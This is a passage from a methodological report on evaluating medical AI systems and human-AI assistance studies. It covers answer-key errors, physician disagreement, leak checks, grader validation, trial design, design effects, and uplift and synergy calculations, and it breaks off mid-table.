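κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means agreement is perfect. Here chance would have produced agreement on about 52.5% of sentences, so kappa is (79.9 − 52.5) / (100 − 52.5), or 0.58. This moderate agreement is one reason for leaving the disputed sentences out.

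In the test, a judge labels each sentence as correct or flawed and explains any flaw. A Claude model then compares the explanation with the clinician's note. On the flawed surgical sentences, o3-mini identified the clinician's error 82% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so 45% of the time. The gap between spotting a bad answer and explaining it was wider on Adversarial MedQA:

| Judge | Bad answers rejected | Clinician's error identified |
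| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 78% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 5% |
| Human clinicians | 44% | 34% |

GPT-4o and the clinicians rejected a similar share of the bad answers, often for a reason the first clinician had not given. Some of those reasons may have been sound, but a judge gets no credit for finding a real error that the first clinician overlooked. The second column therefore probably understates how often judges found a real problem.

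Researchers can also plant errors, so that they know where each one is. *MedPRMBench* (2026) pairs correct chains of medical reasoning with corrupted ones, and 86 physicians in China validated 14,982 candidates. When another physician independently labelled the steps in a sample of corrupted chains, the two sets of labels agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69). Planted errors are easy to score but may not resemble the mistakes a model makes on its own.

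### Rating every plausible action

A management plan has no single correct answer, so Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for both good and bad suggestions on every NOHARM case. The models gave 17,278 suggestions, and merging duplicates left 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. An option might be to order a particular blood test or start a particular drug.

Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, 3 or less means she should not, and anything between is uncertain. The further a rating is from the middle, the more harm a mistake could do. In the student's case, an urgent brain scan might get a 9, because leaving it out could kill him. Sending him home with painkillers might get a 1. Leaving out a needed action is an error of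 omission, and taking a harmful one is an error of commission.

On the options that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, all three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time, compared with about 19% if the raters had chosen numbers at random. The scoring cautiously counted an error as severe only if all three raters had called it severe. If only some of them had, it was counted one level lower.

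The score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for four actions, and omitting them would be one severe error, one moderate error and two mild ones, for a total of 34 points. A plan that leaves out only the action with the severe weight covers 10 points, or 29%, while a plan that includes only that action covers 71%. Wu and colleagues calculate a similar weighted share for how many of the plan's suggestions were appropriate, then combine the two figures so that a plan must do well on both to score highly. They chose the weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights don't measure how much worse doctors consider a severe harm than a mild one.

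Counting omissions as errors makes it possible to score an empty plan, which risked severe harm in 37% of the cases. The 20 main language models and four clinical systems all did better, at 2.9% to 24.6%, but the worst reduced the risk by only a third. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A benchmark that counted only dangerous advice would have missed most of the severe errors and given the empty plan a perfect score.

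Some of these omissions are debatable, because many involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted in a short reply to a colleague. When Wu and colleagues asked for a complete plan, the general-purpose models improved, which suggests that some of the omissions came from misinterpreting the question. The clinical systems got worse under the same instruction, probably because they already had their own instructions. They had the lowest rates of severe error, with no clear difference among the four.

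### When doctors disagree

The NOHARM raters judged specific actions on cases that other specialists had cleaned up. Doctors agree less when they judge whole conversations. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark, tests chatbots on health conversations using criteria written by physicians. These physicians also judged whether individual replies met a set of shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians were not unanimous on 22.5% of the items.

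Differences in how strictly individual physicians marked explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, so replacing the harshest markers would change little. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular combination of reply, criterion and physician, or on chance.

Physicians disagreed on 28% of the items where the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on only 13.4% of the items where the facts were complete but medicine has no settled answer, almost the same as on items with no uncertainty (13.2%). Physicians can apparently agree that a question is unsettled and that a good reply should include this, so case writers can keep medically uncertain cases and concentrate on supplying missing facts. That is unlikely to remove most of the disagreement, though, because these categories explain only about 3%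 of its variation.

HealthBench keeps each physician's vote instead of requiring a consensus, and compares the automatic grader's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other. Both lie between 55% and 75%, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Keeping the separate votes is more honest than forcing a consensus, but 94% of the items had only two markers, so most disagreements are ties and nobody can tell which physician held the unusual view. A third marker would help, as would reporting scores separately for items on which the physicians agreed.

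Laboratory evidence doesn't always settle the correct answer either. A biopsy can do so reliably only when its result is clear. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormalities. In a related study, pathologists who saw the same borderline slide twice gave the same reading only 53% of the time.

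### Errors in established keys, and how to find them

Many widely used benchmarks contain wrong answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks and found 107 that every model got wrong according to the answer key. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same answer. One question asks whether a particular disability scale is enough on its own to measure how stroke patients fare. The key gives "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

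Such agreement is a reason to check the key, but it doesn't prove it wrong, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions, and for 60 of another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinician confirmed these classifications. Removing all 125 questions left the ranking of the twelve models unchanged, so the errors matter more for claims about the models' absolute skill than for their ranking.

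MedCalc-Bench had a much worse problem. It tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one for the risk of stroke. To produce the correct answers, GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes and a program calculated the scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 seemed to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the program counted the same feature twice. A third question required a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

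To repair the answers, five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked each one against the notes. Five more copies then calculated the score without seeing the original answer, and could reply that the notes were insufficient. At least four copies generally had to agree on a new answer. Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers. Each case went to one physician, who usually saw only the notes and the question. The physicians agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

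The 50 cases were deliberately chosen as the worst, so the 80% error rate doesn't apply to the original key as a whole. The new key is also imperfect, since it didn't match the physicians in 13 cases. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a vote among five copies of one model wouldn't catch an error if all five misread a rule in the same way.

The corrections still raised models' scores. Four leading models scored between 62% and 70% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against the revised ones. Some of that gain may come from other models tending to answer as Gemini does, because Gemini produced most of the revised answers. Training on wrong answers can also make a model less accurate. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on the revised ones. Against the physicians' answers, the first copy scored 38% and the second scored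 52%.

### Checking for leaks

Participants can find an answer through a search engine, and a model can have seen it in its training data. Searching the web for key phrases from the question detects the first problem, but the result can go out of date as new pages appear. *PersianMedQA* (2025), a paper on a set of Iranian medical exam questions, reports such a search for a sample of fewer than 50 questions, which found very few exact matches.

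Training data are harder to check because most companies keep them secret. One approach is to see whether the model can reproduce the text. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models received the title and first sentence of published case reports and had to supply the second sentence. Their sentences bore little resemblance to the originals, so the models probably had not memorized the reports word for word. A model could still have learned which diagnosis went with a given title.

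Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. On average, models scored 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. When the options were hidden, the gap grew from 7 points to 14. Memory may explain the gap, but easy questions are also easier to reconstruct. Scores stayed high on the questions that models couldn't reconstruct, so memory probably isn't the main reason for their success.

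Another way to check for leaks into a model's training data is to compare its scores by exam date. If a model does much better on exams from before its training ended than on later ones, a leak is likely. *PersianMedQA* reports steady scores from 2011 to 2024, apart from a dip in 2020 and 2021 that it attributes to harder exams. Differences in difficulty also make this check less reliable, because an unusually easy recent exam could hide a leak. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found few questions from the general licensing exam and none from the specialist exams in a web search. Its separate test for training leaks covered only the questions, which are much easier to find than their answers.

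The most dependable protection is to keep some cases private. Wu and colleagues published 30% of NOHARM and withheld the rest. To see how prior access to the answers would affect scores, they gave one model the published answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern. The check works only while the withheld cases stay private, but each test sends them to the companies whose models are being tested, so Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the clinical systems for connections that store no data.

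### Validating an automatic grader

Marking thousands of free-text answers by hand is too expensive for most studies, so researchers often use a language model instead. They can first test it on answers whose marks they already know. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that their grader accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. Such answers are easy to mark, so they also had an expert, a veterinarian, review 50 of the grader's decisions on free-text answers. The expert agreed with 49, but a doctor might have disagreed with more.

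A grader is usually judged by whether it agrees with doctors as well as doctors agree with each other. NOHARM's grader picks out the actions in a plan and matches them to the rated options. On 1,410 of these decisions, its average kappa with three physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. This shows that the grader can recognise whether a plan includes a brain scan, for example. The original ratings alone determine whether the scan counts as needed, so a grader that matches every action correctly can still produce wrong scores if those ratings are wrong.

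Graders may also give higher marks to answers in their own style. Wu and colleagues marked the answers with Google models, then repeated the marking with other models. OpenAI's models still did well under graders from Anthropic and Google. Wu and colleagues were less satisfied with the grader's strictness, since it often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Warner and colleagues used two graders from different companies on most of their open-ended tests, and found that some graders had enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. That may produce a fairer mark, but the published key is then no longer the standard, and two graders with different knowledge may mark the same answer differently.

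High agreement can also mislead. In the MedHELM benchmark, a panel of model graders agreed with clinicians' marks slightly more than clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43). Borgohain and Mariathas think this is probably because the models mark more consistently, not because their judgement is better.

### Common faults and their signs

Most of these faults leave a trace in the results, but nearly every trace has an innocent explanation as well.

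| Fault | How it shows in the data | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The key is wrong | Experts or unrelated models agree on a different answer | A widespread misconception |
| The case lacks a necessary fact | Experts' answers scatter, or markers split on the same point | Experts from different specialties |
| Researchers chose questions a model got wrong | That model scores near chance, other models do much better, and experts often miss the key | Hard questions and better models |
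| The key follows another country's guidelines | Doctors from one country agree with each other but not with the key | Differences in training or seniority |
| Experts saw the model's answer first | They side with the model against the key, and do so less after a warning | A wrong key, or easier questions after the warning |
| The options give the answer away | Scores fall sharply when researchers remove the options | Questions that make no sense without options |
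| The cases were in the training data | The model does better on old or published cases than on new or private ones | Easier old cases |
| A quick search finds the answer | Unassisted participants who search do far better than those who don't | More careful people search more |
| The key ignores omissions | Short or empty plans get high marks | Cases in which waiting is the right plan |
| The grader is too strict | Doctors give credit for actions that the grader marks as missing | Lenient doctors |
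| The grader favours its own style | The ranking of models changes with the grader | Differences too small to measure |

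## Choosing participants and setting up the conditions

Once the cases and answer key are ready, researchers decide who will answer the questions and what help each group may use. These decisions can make the same chatbot look helpful or useless.

### Who counts as a non-expert

An online panel is the easiest way to reach ordinary adults. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) recruited 1,298 UK adults for the Oxford trial through the survey platform Prolific and balanced each group to resemble the national population. Such a panel still leaves out people who rarely go online.

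Students are easier to bring into a laboratory and watch, but they may not behave like typical patients. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that college students will already be highly motivated and familiar with AI. A chatbot may therefore help students more than it would help a worried 70-year-old patient.

Wu and colleagues used generalist doctors as their non-experts and recruited them through social media and hospital mailing lists. Of the 101 doctors, 82 already used AI at least sometimes. Doctors who dislike AI were probably less likely to volunteer.

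*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with people in general, proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. In a study of patients, the education requirement would exclude some of the people who most need help understanding medical advice.

Researchers also need to check what participants know. A retired nurse on an online panel will be counted as a lay person unless someone asks about her career. Bean and colleagues asked participants to report their medical expertise, education and experience with chatbots, but a short test on separate cases would be more reliable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI changes human performance, advises testing both subject knowledge and AI literacy before assigning anyone to a group.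 Testing afterwards would be too late, because using a chatbot may change how much people know or how expert they feel.

Sometimes a supposed non-expert turns out to be very good at the task. Suppose four lay people each score 50 without AI and 80 with it, while a fifth scores 90 both times. The average uplift is 24 points, but it rises to 30 if the researchers drop the fifth person for being too strong.

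A sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model, so there can be a good reason to exclude people who do well without it. Bowman and colleagues left out two of their ten participants for that reason. But the result then applies only to people whom the AI had plenty of room to help. If researchers use the unassisted scores to decide whom to exclude, they will also remove people who were lucky that day, which makes the rest look weaker than they are. It is better to use a separate screening test with a cut-off fixed in advance, and to report the result with and without the exclusions. Wu and colleagues reported their results with and without four doctors, two who hadn't finished and two who had spent under one minute or over 28 minutes per case. Including them didn't change the conclusions.

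### What the unassisted group may use

Studies use the word "unassisted" for different conditions. Bowman and colleagues allowed no outside resources, not even a web search. Wu and colleagues allowed web searches and medical reference works but no AI. Bean and colleagues told their control group to use whatever they would normally use at home, which usually meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

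A ban on searching suits a sandwiching experiment, in which non-experts have to work without help from experts, because searching would lead them to pages that experts wrote. A health service deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot needs a more realistic comparison, between people using the chatbot and people searching as they normally would.

Keeping AI out of the control group has become harder because search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the links, so participants can get AI advice without looking for it. These summaries were still in limited use when Bean and colleagues collected their data, between August and October 2024. The same instructions today would produce a control group partly assisted by AI.

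Suppose AI raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 60%, and 30% of the control group read a summary that helps them just as much. The control group will then score 46%, and the measured uplift will be 14 points instead of 20.

Researchers can give the control group a search tool without AI summaries, and use browser logs or screen recordings to check that nobody opens a chatbot in another window. Alternatively, they can allow the summaries and describe the study as a comparison between a chatbot and ordinary search. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure the uplift from AI, because the control group also has AI help. With enough money, a study can include both kinds of control group.

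Ideally, the conditions differ only in whether participants have the AI. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control group the same screen with the AI features switched off, since otherwise the assisted group might do better only because its page is easier to use. This is hard to combine with letting people use their normal sources at home, so researchers have to choose between a controlled comparison and a realistic one.

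### Giving experts realistic conditions

A time limit can make doctors look worse than they would at work, as can the ban on references in Microsoft's 2025 study. Readers often can't tell whether a study had a time limit. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline (people's score on the same questions), but only one stated a time limit.

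Researchers can set the time limit by measuring how long doctors normally spend on a similar request. Unlimited time isn't necessarily fairer, because a doctor might spend half an hour on a question that would get five minutes in a clinic, setting a standard that patients rarely receive.

How participants are paid can also affect the results. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for the whole study. Bowman and colleagues' participants earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. A flat fee per task rewards people for finishing quickly, and the quickest way to finish is to copy the chatbot's answer, so the study may find more deference than there would be among people who are actually ill. A bonus for correct answers would help, although it can't reproduce the fear and urgency that Bean and colleagues acknowledge were missing from their scenarios. Participants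 should be paid on the same terms with and without AI.

### Separate groups or the same people twice

Bean and colleagues put each participant in one of four groups. Three groups each had a different chatbot, and the fourth had none. Wu and colleagues used a crossover design, in which every doctor worked under every condition.

A crossover removes much of the noise that comes from some people being better than others. Suppose N people take part, each score has variance σ², and the correlation between one person's scores in the two conditions is r. If each person answers once per condition, the variance of the estimated uplift is:

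separate groups: 4σ² / N

crossover: 2σ²(1 − r) / N

When participants' scores with and without AI have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial, in which everyone works under both conditions, needs only a quarter as many people as a trial with separate groups to be equally precise. This is a big advantage when the participants are busy doctors.

The disadvantage is that the first condition can affect the second. A doctor who has just seen a chatbot list five warning signs may remember to look for them in her next case, which she does without it. This is called carry-over, and here it would make the uplift look too small. Participants also improve with practice and get tired, whichever condition comes first.

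Wu and colleagues varied the order of the conditions between doctors and adjusted for each case's position in the sequence, so that practice and tiredness affected all conditions about equally. This works less well for carry-over, which may be much stronger from AI to no AI than the other way round. If working with AI first adds four points to later unassisted scores, and half the participants work with AI first, the unassisted average rises by two points and the measured uplift falls by two. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first condition each participant met, which compares separate groups and so removes carry-over but reduces precision.

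Bowman and colleagues had everyone finish the assisted questions before starting the unassisted ones. They point out that any learning would make the AI look less useful, so learning can't explain the uplift they found. However, tiredness or boredom after 100 questions would lower the unassisted scores and exaggerate the uplift.

In a crossover study, no participant should see the same case twice, because they might remember it. Researchers usually rotate the cases so that each one goes to some participants with AI and to others without it. If each condition has its own cases, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, an easier set in the AI condition can be mistaken for a benefit of AI.

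Separate groups are usually the better choice for lay people, who are cheap to recruit and may learn a lot from their first conversation with a chatbot.

### Whether participants answer before seeing the AI

*Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of giving doctors AI advice. In AI-first assistance, the doctor sees the AI's answer together with the case. In AI-follow-up assistance, she makes her own judgement before the AI offers suggestions. In request-driven assistance, she consults the AI when she wants to. Wu and colleagues' study was request-driven. The Oxford trial was nearly so, except that participants in the chatbot groups had to send at least one message.

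Collecting answers before participants use the AI shows what it changed. If 15 answers in 100 go from wrong to right and five go from right to wrong, the uplift is 10 percentage points, but only the earlier answers show that the AI misled anyone. People also correct themselves when they think again, so the control group needs a second attempt too. Otherwise, researchers will attribute the benefit of rethinking to the AI.

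Answering first may also improve the final decision. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. Sánchez (*Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026) describes good use of AI as forming hypotheses first and then treating the output as one more piece of evidence, but presents this as a conceptual framework, not an observation of doctors. If patients at home open the chatbot before thinking about the problem, a study that makes participants answer first will probably underestimate how often the chatbot misleads patients.

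### How to ask the AI alone

The score for AI alone depends on the prompt. Bowman and colleagues' model got 57% of exam questions right when given only the question, and 62% when they first showed it five example questions with answers. It got 66% when they also had it write out its reasoning 20 times and used the answer from the version that an automatic scorer rated highest. People who scored 64% with the model's help would have outscored the model alone under the first two methods but not the third. The example questions also needed correct answers, which non-experts supervising a model on a new task wouldn't have.

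It is therefore useful to report one score from a prompt that an ordinary user might write and another from the best prompt the researchers can find. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, answer format and tools. Wu and colleagues gave the models a prompt almost identical to the doctors' instructions. Bean and colleagues asked their models for the disposition and the possible conditions in separate prompts, because the models were less likely to keep to the multiple-choice format when asked both together.

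An AI tested alone also gets the complete case, while a user may leave out details. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 94.7% of attempts when given the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues had kept the conversations, so they could separate this drop from the later loss that occurred when people ignored a correct suggestion. Simulated patients can't replace real users here because their results did not match those of the human participants.

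### Assigned condition and actual use

Some people who have access to an AI don't use it, as happened in Wu and colleagues' study, and some people in the control group use one anyway. The safest analysis compares everyone assigned to AI with everyone assigned to work without it, whether or not they used it. Because assignment was random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. This comparison measures the effect of offering the AI or telling people to use it, which is often what a hospital wants to know.

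Comparing users with non-users undoes the randomisation, because people choose whether to use the AI. Suppose 100 doctors are randomly assigned a useless chatbot and 100 are assigned none. In the chatbot group, the 50 most careful doctors use it and average 70, while the other 50 ignore it and average 50. The control group has the same mix of doctors and averages 60. Comparing the assigned groups correctly shows no effect, since both average 60. But the 50 users average 70 and the 150 non-users average 56.7, so the useless chatbot appears to add more than 13 points.

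The bias can also go in the opposite direction if doctors use the AI mainly for hard cases. Wu and colleagues found a larger gap between users and non-users than between the assigned conditions, but they call that analysis "exploratory and non-causal" because doctors' skill and the difficulty of the case may both affect whether they use the AI.

Researchers can estimate the effect of using the AI by dividing the difference in scores between the assigned groups by the difference in their rates of AI use. If 70% of the assisted group and 10% of the control group use the AI, and the assisted group scores 6 points higher, the estimate is 6 / (0.7 − 0.1) = 10 points. This estimate applies to the people whose use depended on their assignment, and it is valid only if assignment affected scores solely through AI use. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends it as a supplement to the main analysis.

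Dropouts can spoil the randomisation in the same way. In the Oxford trial, 101 people left after learning which group they were in: 20 from the control group and between 25 and 30 from each chatbot group. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. Bean and colleagues also replaced 98 participants whose chatbot had failed to respond, so their results describe chatbots that work properly.

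### Why cases count as a sample

Researchers usually want to know how people would do on future patients, and the cases in a study are only a sample of those patients. Ten cases are a small sample even if thousands of people answer them, because people tend to get the same cases right or wrong. For example, if a case describes a student with a misleading headache, it will mislead most of the people who read it.

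The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (responses per case − 1) × correlation within a case

Suppose one group gives 600 responses on ten cases, or 60 per case, and the correlation between two responses to the same case is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so the 600 responses estimate the group's level of performance about as precisely as 600 / 6.9 ≈ 87 independent responses would.

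Recruiting more people without adding scenarios does little to make the results more precise for similar scenarios in general. Across all four groups, the Oxford trial collected 2,400 responses on its ten scenarios, and 43% of them gave the right disposition. Bean and colleagues report a margin of error of 2 points, which treats the responses as independent and is reasonable for a statement about those ten scenarios. If the correlation between responses to the same scenario were again 0.1, the 2,400 responses would be equivalent to only about 96 independent ones, and the margin for similar scenarios in general would be about 10 points. With ten scenarios and that correlation, the equivalent number can never exceed 100, however many people take part.

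Altered versions of a case have the same limitation. NOHARM has 1,100 items, but they are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. The 1,100 items therefore provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. Wu and colleagues accounted for this by drawing whole cases at random when they calculated the models' margins of error.

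Uplift is easier to measure than absolute performance if all conditions use the same cases, because a hard case lowers both the assisted and the unassisted score, and its difficulty cancels out. The uncertainty from the choice of cases then depends on how much the benefit of assistance varies between them. Suppose AI adds 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between cases. With ten cases, this variation alone gives the average uplift a standard error of 15 / √10, or 4.7 points, and a 95% margin of about 11. Even with a million participants, the study couldn't rule out that the AI has no benefit on cases of this kind. With 100 cases, the margin would be about 3 points. If the AI helped equally on every case, the number of cases would hardly matter.

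The suitable analysis is a mixed-effects model with crossed random effects for participants and cases, and a random slope for assistance by case:

score = average + uplift × assisted + person + case + case-specific effect × assisted + error

"Assisted" is 1 with AI and 0 without. The person term allows some people to be better than others, and the case term allows some cases to be harder. The case-specific effect is a random slope, which allows the AI to help more on some cases than on others. A crossover study should also have a random slope for each person, and answers scored only as right or wrong need the logistic version of the model.

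Wu and colleagues' model included terms for person and case but did not let the effect of assistance vary among them. Their margin of error may therefore be slightly too narrow for new cases, though this matters much less with 100 cases than with ten. Bean and colleagues used chi-squared tests, which treat all 600 responses in a group as independent, even though most participants answered twice. Their analysis is also a weaker basis for claims about other illnesses.

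Testing whether uplift differs between two groups, such as lay people and doctors, takes more participants than testing for uplift itself, about four times as many by the estimate in *Principles and Guidelines*.

### Current reporting guidelines

No single checklist covers everything that a study of people using medical chatbots should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemical and biological risks, has the clearest rules on human baselines, which work just as well in medicine. Under these rules, a report should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. A report without a human baseline should explain why it has none.

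CONSORT-AI is the standard for reporting clinical trials of AI, and SPIRIT-AI is the standard for their protocols. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that both assume the treatment stays the same throughout, but a company can update a chatbot during a study. It recommends fixing the model version and registering the main outcome and exclusion rules in advance. Nobody has yet shown that following the paper's own combination of guidelines improves studies.

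The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is for studies that score a chatbot's health advice. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice to parents about vitamin D, CHART calls for full details of the model, the prompts, the reference answers and any harmful replies, and for an archive of the responses. The model's exact version matters because a company can change the model without renaming the chatbot. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, which used questions from patients with brain diseases that affect their sight, cites a review that found very uneven reporting of model versions, dates and prompts. CHART's items describe the chatbot rather than its users, so a trial with human participants should also follow CONSORT-AI.

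### Checklist for judging a finished study

- **Assignment:** Did chance decide who worked with AI, or did people choose?
- **Non-experts:** Did the researchers test what participants knew before the study began, and do the participants resemble the people in the study's conclusions?
- **Exclusions:** Did the researchers set the rules before seeing the scores, and does the result hold with everyone included?
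- **Control group:** What could unassisted participants look up, and did anyone check whether they saw AI summaries or used a chatbot?
- **Experts:** Did the doctors have the references and the time that they would have at work?
- **Order:** In a crossover, did the order vary, and is the result similar when only each person's first condition counts?
- **Cases:** Did the same cases appear in every condition, and how many were there?
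- **First answers:** If participants answered before seeing the AI, did the control group get a second attempt too?
- **AI alone:** Which model version and prompt produced the score, and did the model get information that users had to supply themselves?
- **Use:** Does the main result compare people by assigned condition, and how many in each group actually used AI?
- **Dropouts:** Did more people leave one group than another?
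- **Marking:** Did the markers know which answers came from people with AI?
- **Margin of error:** Does it allow for differences between cases as well as between people?
- **Plan and funding:** Is the main outcome the one the researchers registered, and did the AI's maker pay for the study?

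## Calculating how much help or harm the AI did

Once researchers have marked the answers, they can combine the scores into three figures:

uplift = assisted score − unassisted score

gap closed = uplift of non-experts / (unassisted experts' score − unassisted non-experts' score)

synergy margin = assisted score − the higher of the unassisted score and the score for AI alone

There is synergy if the last figure is above zero.

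An invented example shows why all three are worth calculating. An AI gets 80 of 100 questions right. Non-experts score 45% without it and 74% with it, and experts score 75% without it. The non-experts' uplift is 29 points, which closes 97% of the 30-point gap between them and the experts. But anyone who copied the AI's answers would have scored 80%, so the synergy margin is −6 points.

Gap closed depends heavily on the experts' score. If the experts in the example had scored 70%, gap closed would be 116%, and if they had scored 80%, it would be 83%. Bowman and colleagues' participants rose from 57% to 75% on exam questions with a model's help, which closes 55% of the gap to an expert score of 90%. That 90% was an earlier estimate of what a committee of experts might achieve, and nobody had tested experts on the questions. If experts would actually score 80%, the same uplift would close 80%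 of the gap.

A narrow gap also makes a small uplift look large. In the GPT-3 study, a five-point uplift would close 12% of the 42-point gap on diagnosis but 29% of the 17-point gap on disposition. The same problem affects "performance gap recovered", the equivalent ratio that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes for strong models trained by weaker ones.

Synergy is harder to achieve than uplift. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pooled many experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

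### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

An overall score hides what happens when the AI makes a mistake. Researchers can separate the two situations with this formula:

assisted accuracy = p × a1 + (1 − p) × a0

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a1 is the person's assisted accuracy on questions the AI gets right, and a0 is the person's assisted accuracy on questions it gets wrong. In the invented example, the non-experts score 90% when the AI is right and 10% when it is wrong, so their overall score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. Suppose assisted experts score 92% and 60% in the same two cases, for 85.6% overall. They achieve synergy because they outscore both the AI and unassisted experts.

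| Invented example | Unassisted | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, AI 80% accurate | Overall, AI 50% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts | 45% | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Experts | 75% | 92% | 60% | 85.6% | 76% |

Medical training adds only two points when the AI is right, but 50 points when it is wrong. In a study that used only questions the AI answers correctly, training would therefore seem to hardly matter once everybody has the tool.

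The formula also gives the accuracy at which the AI stops helping and starts to do harm. At that point the assisted score equals the unassisted score, u:

p × a1 + (1 − p) × a0 = u, so p = (u − a0) / (a1 − a0)

The AI starts to harm the non-experts when its accuracy falls below (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 44%. It starts to harm the experts slightly sooner, below (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.92 − 0.60), or about 47%, because they did well without it and have less to gain. But the experts lose much less as the AI gets worse. With an AI that is 30% accurate, the non-experts would score 34%, 11 points below their unassisted score, while the experts would score about 70%, five points below theirs.

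These calculations assume that a1 and a0 don't change when the AI's accuracy does. In practice, people who notice that an AI is often wrong will probably trust it less, and a weak model's mistakes may be easier to spot. The calculations also assume that unassisted scores stay constant, which is reasonable if a worse model answers the same questions but not if the questions get harder.

Researchers can measure how much the AI's wrong answers lowered non-experts' scores by comparing the assisted and unassisted groups on the questions the AI got wrong. The non-experts scored 10% on those questions with the AI and 45% on all questions without it. That 35-point difference is the harm done by the AI only if they would also have scored 45% on the questions it got wrong. If the AI fails on the hardest questions, they might have scored 20% on them unassisted, and the loss would be 10 points.

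### One data set, opposite headlines

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one of them, 21 clinicians from a hospital in Siena read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and 66% afterwards. The AI was right 70% of the time.

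| Comparator | Clinicians with AI (66%) | Possible headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians alone (59%) | 7 points better | AI makes clinicians better at reading ECGs |
| AI alone (70%) | 4 points worse | Clinicians make AI worse at reading ECGs |
| Always choosing whichever of the two was right (80%) | 13 points worse | Clinicians and AI waste much of what they know between them |

All three headlines are accurate. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI for its clinicians needs the comparison with clinicians alone, while one considering letting the AI read ECGs by itself needs the comparison with AI alone. Nobody could reach 80% in practice, because that would take hindsight, but the figure shows that the clinicians and the AI often made different mistakes. The AI in this study was simulated, so its 70% doesn't describe a real product.

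The comparison with AI alone is the more demanding test of supervision, because copying the AI takes no medical knowledge. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and an artificial language. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to a chatbot, an uplift of 16 points. But the chatbot alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

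### Helpful and harmful switching

Because the ECG clinicians answered first, Campagner and colleagues could count how often the AI changed their minds for better or worse over 840 decisions:

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 415 | 0 |
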